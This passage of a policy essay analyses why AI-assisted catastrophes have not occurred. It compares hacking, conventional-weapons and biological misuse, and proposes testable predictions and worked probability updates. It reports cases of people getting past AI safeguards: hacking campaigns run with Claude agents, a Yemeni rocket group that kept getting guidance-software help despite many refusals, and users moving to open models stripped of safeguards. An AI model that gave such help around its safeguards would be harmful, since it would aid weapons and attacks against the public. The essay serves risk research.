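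Orange also found that AI had not run any of these attacks by itself. This seems to contradict Anthropic, but the two companies have different evidence. Anthropic can read an attacker's instructions to Claude, whereas an investigator examining a victim's systems may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent entered the commands. Hackers are clearly using AI more, but there is much less evidence that AI caused the growth in hacking.

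### The rocket group in Yemen

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the most useful here because the group tried its weapon in the field.

The group worked in the north of the country on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop the guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once in different roles, with one writing code while another reviewed it.

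Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the software work went ahead. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only a limited part of the programme. It has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but the group's conversations with its model would not necessarily reveal one. It also inferred that the test had failed from what the group asked afterwards.

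The failure is only weak evidence that physical work was the main obstacle, because experienced engineers' rockets also fail and the fault may have been in the software that Claude helped write. The case is better evidence about safeguards, which did not stop the group from getting substantial help even though its members were working on weapons and triggered many refusals.

### Five differences between the fields

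Hacking is easier than biological weapons work in almost every way that matters to an attacker.

| | Hacking | Conventional weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated people | Many criminals, spies and activists | Armies, armed groups and some lone attackers | Very few known |
| Physical work | Usually none | Building and testing hardware | Laboratory work and delivery |
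| Feedback after failure | Seconds to days | Immediate in a test, but each test needs new hardware | Often weeks or months |
| Safeguards | Uneven, but stricter on the most capable models | Incomplete, with new classifiers added recently | The strictest |
| Model capability | Agents can carry out much of an attack | Models can write and test control software | Strong on written tasks, unproven for beginners in the laboratory |

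The supply of motivated hackers is large and partly state-funded. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. Orange counts 114 active extortion groups, up from 33 in 2020. By comparison, Righetti's figures for epidemic weapons imply that two or three people a year spend a month or more trying to make one.

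Fast feedback matters because an attacker who can try often can succeed even when each attempt will probably fail. Another group in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. If each such attack had an independent 5% chance of success (an invented number), 30 attacks would have a 79% chance of at least one success. AI can write a new plan for growing a virus in minutes, but it can't make cells grow much faster. Someone who could fit only two attempts into a year would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at the same odds per attempt.

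Hackers can also leave much of this trial and error to an agent. The Russia-linked group's agents could test their own changes because both the malware and the security products were software. In biology, a person has to carry out each test unless they have an automated laboratory.

### What the comparison implies

Safeguards do not always keep AI misuse rare. Anthropic had safeguards against hacking, and Claude refused many malicious requests, but spies, criminals and lone activists all ran large hacking campaigns with Claude's help. The stricter safeguards in biology may still have been enough to keep misuse rare there.

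The areas where misuse grew fit two of the rival explanations. If few people want mass death, AI misuse should grow first in fields that attract many people, such as theft and spying. If practical barriers hold attackers back, it should grow first where attackers need only a computer. Hacking meets both conditions. The rocket group had the motive but had to build hardware, and as far as anyone can tell, it got software but no working weapon. Boko Haram likewise used AI for conventional fighting, where it already had weapons and experienced people.

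The comparison can't show which of these two explanations matters more, because hacking is easier on all five points in the table. It also can't rule out the "not yet" explanation, because models became good at writing code before anyone showed that they could help a beginner in a laboratory. That alone would make misuse grow first in hacking.

Comparing different kinds of hacking removes some of these complications. A thief and a saboteur can use the same models, face similar safeguards and work at a keyboard. Yet theft and spying are common, while cyberattacks intended to kill many people are almost unknown, which points towards motive as the explanation. The comparison isn't perfect, because sabotaging industrial equipment has usually taken specialist knowledge and months of planning. Wilson notes that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, took years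 and involved building a replica of Iran's centrifuges.

AI is now lowering that barrier. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against the controllers that run pumps and other industrial machinery. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" (The Record, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). If destructive attacks remain rare, a lack of motive will explain that more convincingly than a lack of skill.

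### Objections to the inference

Supporters of safeguards can point out that hacking is not a fair test of the protections in biology. Anthropic's biological classifiers block whole areas of dangerous research, but a classifier that blocked all work on software vulnerabilities would also stop security teams from using AI to fix them.

The hacking cases offer some support for this objection. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, and all the hackers in its report used its other models. The safeguards may have kept hackers out, or the hackers may not have needed a better model. Either way, strict safeguards on the best models did little for the victims, because the other models were good enough for theft. In biology, a weaker model may be a much greater handicap, as Anthropic believes it was for the bird flu researcher. Equally strong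 safeguards could therefore prevent more harm in biology than in hacking.

Money is another important difference. A successful extortionist gets paid and can try again, while someone planning mass murder expects no income and may expect to die. From the growth in criminal hacking, we can learn how quickly people adopt AI when it is profitable, but not how many people would kill on a large scale for no profit. That growth therefore supports the few-attackers view only by showing that incentives matter.

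Some of the contrast may also arise because hacking is easier to detect. Victims of extortion know about it because the extortionist contacts them, whereas a secret weapons project has no victims until it succeeds. Attempts at biological misuse may therefore have grown more than the public record shows. Undetected attempts don't explain the absence of catastrophes, though, because a catastrophe would be noticed.

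### Whether any cyberattack has been a catastrophe

Even in hacking, where AI misuse is common, no publicly known attack up to early December 2026 clearly meets the minimum of a thousand deaths or comparable economic damage. The nearest candidate is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it.

AI's role in the theft is uncertain. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts suspect the hackers used AI to research targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this. According to Binance's account, described in Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the hackers prepared for months, which included staging a fake job interview. They then used a hijacked computer and one of Binance's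 internal AI tools to take over two developers' systems. The account doesn't establish whether they could have done this without the tool.

Whether $6.3 billion is comparable to a thousand deaths depends on how one values a life. US agencies typically value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which would put the threshold at about $13 billion, twice the amount stolen. British officials use a little over £2 million, which would make the theft large enough. But a theft moves wealth from one owner to another, whereas deaths and destroyed property are losses to society as a whole. About $2.85 billion of the money had also been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and the full amount stolen is only about 6% of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used as their threshold for economic damage. Along with the doubt about AI's role, these are good reasons not to count the theft as an AI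 misuse catastrophe.

Attacks on infrastructure have come closer to the kind of harm people fear, but on a small scale. In August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Hackers backed by Iran also reportedly caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. The AI-generated scripts in the US warning target a type of controller involved in the water attacks, but The Record describes their use as mainly reconnaissance and preparation, so it is unclear how much of the disruption AI caused.

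The attacks on refrigerators that autumn were more widespread, but as Sabin notes, no clear evidence connects them to AI. *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) reports that hackers raised the temperature of supermarket fridges and freezers in at least six European countries, weeks after a similar attack affected about 700 shops in France. The hackers also changed the settings of freezers used by the French blood service, but the blood products were safe, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised* (2026).

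AI may have contributed to the most disruptive events of the period without anyone misusing it. In November, computer failures grounded all US air traffic and cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries. Wilson reports that US officials blamed a rush to update software, at a time when AI was helping organisations find bugs faster than they could fix them.

Several predictions about AI and hacking are still open. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to widen the gap by 2027 between organisations that could keep up with the threat and those that could not. It did not forecast mass death. In November 2026, Britain's cyber chief said that the country was likely to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026). An attack could fulfil that forecast while doing no more damage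 than the attacks on American water systems.

In his latest warning, in September 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months (about March to September 2027). As in his 2023 testimony, he was describing what AI could become able to do, not forecasting an attack by a particular date. If the agents acted without anyone directing them to cause harm, the result would be a loss of control over AI rather than a misuse catastrophe.

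## Observable predictions that tell the explanations apart

The rival explanations all predict that catastrophes will be rare or absent, so counting catastrophes can't tell them apart. Their predictions differ on the lesser events that should come first, namely how many people seriously try to cause mass death with AI's help and what stops them.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often attempts succeed and how severe the successful attacks are. A shortage of attackers and slow adoption both make attempts rare, while practical barriers, safeguards and weak models lower the success rate. Investigators can tell those last three apart only if they know the step at which each attempt failed.

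### What to expect by the end of 2028

Each column below lists what should happen in 2027 and 2028 if one explanation accounts for most of the absence of catastrophes. "Serious" means the person wants to kill many people and has spent at least a month on the project. The numbers are rough thresholds, chosen so that actual counts could contradict them.

| Observation | Practical barriers | Few attackers | Slow adoption | Safeguards | Not yet |
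| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious requests for AI's help | Dozens a year, many of them answered | Five a year or fewer, even where models answer | Few in 2027, several times as many in 2028 | Dozens a year, mostly refused | A rise after each stronger generation of models |
| Blocked attempts | People who get past a block fail later anyway | Nearly all blocked people turn out to be harmless | More blocks as groups turn to new weapons | Blocked people give up or move to other models | More blocks, at later stages of the work |
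| Failed laboratory efforts | Twenty or more, most with sound advice | Fewer than five | Hardly any before late 2028 | Few, mostly by users of unprotected models | More each year, each getting further |
| Foiled plots | Police find weapons that would not have worked | Almost all involve guns, knives or bombs | Unfamiliar weapons begin to appear | Suspects' chat records show refusals that held them up | Plots get further as models improve |
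| Repeated laboratory trials | Beginners fail even with correct advice | No prediction | AI already helps a lot | AI helps a lot when its safeguards are off | Newer models help much more than those of 2025 |
| Events after open-weight releases | Little change | Little change | Little change until groups learn to use the models | More attempts get usable help | A rise once the models are good enough, among users of closed models too |

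The end of 2028 is a sensible deadline because Kimi K3's weights have been public since July 2026, which leaves time for a year of adoption and a year of preparation. The prevention paradox has no column because it makes the same predictions as the safeguards explanation.

Failed laboratory efforts are the best evidence of whether practical barriers or a shortage of attackers has prevented catastrophes. If dozens of people want to cause mass death and get sound advice from AI models, some of them should leave failed projects behind, as Aum Shinrikyo did. There should be almost no such failures if almost nobody wants to cause mass death, even if the models answer freely.

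The slow-adoption and few-attackers explanations are harder to separate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as companies build it into everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A gradual increase in AI-assisted bombings would match that forecast but fit both explanations equally well. A better test is whether any group starts moving to a kind of weapon it has never used. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* found in May 2026 that many of the feared uses were still hypothetical. If that is still true at the end of 2028, some groups will have had chatbots for five years, and the absence of these uses will look more like a lack of interest than slow adoption.

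The "not yet" and slow-adoption explanations both imply that attempts will rise later, but at different times. If models have been too weak, attempts should rise soon after trials first show that AI gives beginners substantial help, whereas if groups are slow to adopt AI, the rise should come years after those trials.

Researchers can test the "not yet" explanation against the safeguards explanation by looking at what people do with models that lack safeguards. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported that about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had been deliberately tuned to have none. Offenders who make images of child sexual abuse favor open models, partly because these run offline, where nobody moderates them. This is a partial precedent for what the safeguards explanation predicts, which is that people blocked by safeguards will move to models without them.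 It is partial because making an image takes only a computer, and because far more people seem to want such images than want mass death.

### How large a rise would be noticeable

The closest thing to a public count of precursors is ICCT's list of at least eleven plots involving AI, or about one every two months. At that rate, another year should bring about six more. There would have to be about 13 new plots in that year before the probability of such a rise occurring by chance fell below 5%.

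Even a clear rise in the share of plots that involve AI would be ambiguous, because as chatbot use spreads, more plotters will have consulted one, whether or not it helped. That share is therefore less informative than what the plotters were trying to build and how far they got.

The numbers may also come out about three years late, as news of Boko Haram's AI training did. Anyone who scores the table at the end of 2028 should therefore score it again in 2031, counting only events up to the original cut-off date.

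### A worked update

Suppose someone starts by giving each explanation a 20% chance of being the main one. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, investigators have documented 20 people or groups, working separately, who spent months trying to make a biological weapon. Nearly all got sound advice from AI, and all failed at producing or delivering the agent. Both this pattern and the probabilities in the table are invented.

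| Main explanation | Starting weight | Probability of the pattern | Weight × probability | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical barriers | 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Few attackers | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Slow adoption | 20% | 8% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Safeguards | 20% | 12% | 2.4% | 15% |
| Not yet | 20% | 16% | 3.2% | 20% |

The fourth column adds up to 16%, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new weights. The practical-barriers explanation gains the most weight because it predicts this pattern. The few-attackers explanation loses the most because 20 serious projects in two years is far more than it predicts. "Not yet" stays at 20% because models that are improving but not good enough would also lead to failures in the laboratory.

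The likelihood ratio between practical barriers and few attackers is ten (40% divided by 4%), so someone who initially thought the few-attackers explanation ten times as plausible would end up considering the two equally likely. The example uses equal starting weights for convenience, and they don't reasonably summarize what people already know.

The result also depends on how investigators find their cases. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves little for the police to discover, so the known cases will mostly be people who got help, even if safeguards stopped many others. A reader who takes this into account might raise the probability of the pattern under the safeguards explanation from 12% to 32%. With the same 20 cases, the weight on safeguards then rises from 15% to 32%, and the weight on practical barriers falls from 50% to 40%.

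The calculation also assumes that the right explanation is on the list. *Dark Speculation* warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and recommends systematically writing and refining scenarios of unprecedented catastrophes. The table of predictions is open to the same criticism, because it draws a good deal on Aum and the plots of the past two years. If an observed pattern is improbable in every column, the sensible response is to look for a missing explanation rather than pick the least improbable column.

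### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of an imagined event, the first major terrorist attack carried out by cyber, biological or chemical means with the help of AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a future failure and work out what could have led to it. The authors include Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members. They examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute, describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

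Predictions about how an attack will happen can be tested only when one happens. Years without an attack therefore can't refute the nine predictions, and the predictions can't explain why no attack has occurred. This is not a flaw, given their purpose. Casper told the Harvard Gazette he hoped the paper would help prevent such an attack or, failing that, speed up a better-informed discussion afterwards (Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

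The paper's low threshold for a major attack makes a test more likely. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which follows the definitions in some laws on advanced AI. If attacks become a third as common with each tenfold increase in casualties, those with more than 50 casualties should be about four times as common as those with more than 1,000. The first attack to meet the threshold would probably fall well short of a misuse catastrophe.

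One of the two predictions Casper discussed in the interview concerns the kind of attack. He pointed to biological, chemical and cyber risks, the ones that companies and government institutes mainly watch. Naming all three does little to separate the explanations, but knowing which came first would help. A cyberattack would fit the view that physical work holds attackers back. A biological attack by someone without training would be strong evidence against that view. A chemical attack would be less informative, because Aum managed one in 1995 without AI.

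His other prediction is that the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This bears directly on the safeguards explanation, but it would be hard to disprove. It excludes only closed models with good safeguards, and after an attack, people will be tempted to call any safeguards that failed "poor". To prevent that, someone would have to rate the models beforehand, for example by how many dangerous questions each one refuses. Even then, most of the rival explanations also imply that a successful attacker used a model that answered his questions. Evidence that better-protected models had first refused to help him would support the safeguards explanation much more strongly.

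Other details of a first attack would help test the remaining explanations. The attacker's training matters for practical barriers, and the time between a model's release and the attack matters for slow adoption and "not yet". Evidence that a developer made a mistake matters for safeguards, but only if the attacker could not have succeeded without that mistake. Pazzanese reports the paper's conclusion that the choices companies and governments are making now will largely determine what happens. That conclusion assumes that attackers' motives and practical barriers won't be enough protection, so it isn't further evidence against those two explanations.

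The predictions also leave out conventional weapons, which feature in nearly all the known plots that involved AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (September 2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If someone used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the Belfer paper's casualty threshold but test none of its predictions. Judging by the record so far, this may be the most likely kind of first major attack.

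### When several barriers would each have been enough

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and it refuses. He also lacks the skill to grow the agent, and the police are already watching him. If any one of these obstacles were removed, he would still fail because of the other two, so the failure can't be attributed to any one of them. Bleek judged that the failure of Aum's biological weapons effort was overdetermined in this way.

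In an invented example with less reliable obstacles, there are 100 attempts, and refusals, laboratory difficulty and the police each independently stop 90% of the attempts that reach them.

| Obstacle, in order | Attempts that reach it | Attempts it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 100 | 90 |
| Laboratory difficulty | 10 | 9 |
| Police | 1 | 0.9 |

On average, 0.1 attempts succeed. All three obstacles are equally strong, but a count of where attempts stopped would give refusals 90% of the credit because they come first. This is a serious problem for the safeguards column in the table of predictions, because we would expect many attempts to end at a refusal whether safeguards were essential or laboratory work would have stopped nearly all of those people anyway.

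Of the 90 attempts that refusals stopped, 89.1 would have failed later. Yet without refusals, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 1. Safeguards can therefore make no difference to almost everyone they stop and still be reckless to remove. Removing any one of the three obstacles while keeping the other two would add 0.9 expected successes. These separate effects add up to 2.7, but together the obstacles prevent 99.9 successes. Most of the effect therefore comes from the obstacles in combination, and there is no correct way to divide it among them.

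A better measure is the share of attempts that each obstacle stops among those that reach it, which is 90% for all three here. Records of real attackers will rarely show this share for the later obstacles, because so few people get that far. Researchers can estimate some of these shares by testing each step separately with volunteers and harmless materials, letting everyone attempt each step even if they failed the one before. They also need to check for obstacles that weaken together. If one model can both explain the laboratory work and advise on avoiding the police, multiplying the separate estimates will understate the chance that an attempt succeeds.

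### How the record is biased

Official secrecy hides foiled plots, which makes attackers look rarer than they are. Even public cases can lack detail. When police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that he had used AI, but ICCT notes that the details are still concealed. Researchers can count such a case as a plot involving AI, but they can't tell from it whether a model refused, helped or made no difference.

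Companies control the records of what people asked their models. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, but it chose the cases in the latest report because they were notable, so we can't tell from their number whether misuse is growing. A company's records can also point to the wrong person. One extortionist in the latest report stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the requests would at first have seemed to come from the victim.

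It has also become harder to judge an attacker's skill from the attack. Anthropic's investigators say that the sophistication of a hacking operation no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The same problem could arise with weapons. Investigators would once have attributed an expertly made weapon to a trained scientist and concluded that AI was irrelevant. They may now need the suspect's conversations with a model to tell a scientist from an amateur who got good advice from it.

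Offline models leave the most awkward gap in the evidence, because company records don't show the people who used them to get around company safeguards. An analyst who sees only those records will find that refused users seem to disappear and may conclude that they gave up, when some may have downloaded a model instead. These missing cases make both the safeguards explanation and the few-attackers explanation look stronger than they should.

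Comparing events before and after an open-weight release also needs a baseline. Lambert makes this point about the theft from Binance, which came to light just after October's wave of software vulnerabilities. Cryptocurrency companies have a long history of large thefts, so one more is poor evidence that the new vulnerabilities were causing harm. Biological attacks are very rare, so one after a release would be more striking, but it still couldn't establish a trend.

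### Which explanations are easiest to test now

The "not yet" explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can repeat the laboratory trials with current models without having to find any attackers. They could have an answer within a year.

The same trials can test part of the practical-barriers explanation by showing whether production is hard for a beginner, but nobody can ethically run a realistic test of delivery. Volunteers may also be more or less persistent than real attackers after failing.

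Outsiders can test only part of the safeguards explanation now. They can measure how often models refuse requests and how easily people get around the refusals. Whether the refusals prevented any harm depends on who was asking, and a fair comparison with open-weight models can't begin before 2028.

Slow adoption ranks fourth. The best evidence comes from people who have left armed groups, and it takes years to collect. Juelich interviewed former Boko Haram members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, years after the group had started using AI (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Ingram, in *the handler was the app*, points out that the findings exist only because someone got those men out and someone else interviewed them at length about how they built bombs. Company records could not have replaced that work. But interviews with members of groups that never tried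 a biological weapon won't easily show whether those groups were slow or simply didn't want one.

The few-attackers explanation is even harder to test, because surveys and police records cannot identify people who would attempt an attack only if they expected to succeed. The prevention paradox is the hardest, because its supporters must show first that safeguards prevented a catastrophe and then that the warnings deserve the credit.

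### The data that would help most

The most valuable missing data would link what AI companies see to what the police later find. Companies could report how many people, not requests, they blocked from getting help with mass-casualty weapons, how many of those people returned under another name, and how many they referred to the authorities. The authorities could then publish, without names, how many of the referred people had intended to kill on a large scale and how far they had got.

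Even a fairly small number of referrals would be informative. Suppose companies referred 60 people to the police over such requests, and the police found that none had intended mass harm. If 10% of such people had that intention, the chance of finding none among 60 would be only about 0.2%. The result would be strong evidence against a claim that companies are turning away large numbers of would-be mass killers. A true share of up to about 5% would still be plausible, however, and the police can misjudge what someone intended.

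DNA suppliers could provide a second, more independent source. From October 2027, suppliers approved under the new US policy will have to report flagged orders. If the government published yearly totals and the results of follow-up checks, the figures could reveal some attackers who used offline models, because many of them would still need to buy genetic material. The figures would not cover other weapons or purchases from suppliers outside the scheme, so governments would still need to publish totals for foiled plots and the stage each had reached.

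These counts would be more useful with forecasts to compare them against. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, on subjects that include losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. It could also ask them how many flagged orders, failed laboratory projects and AI-assisted plots they expect each year. These forecasts could be scored within a year or two, whereas forecasts of catastrophe may take decades to score.
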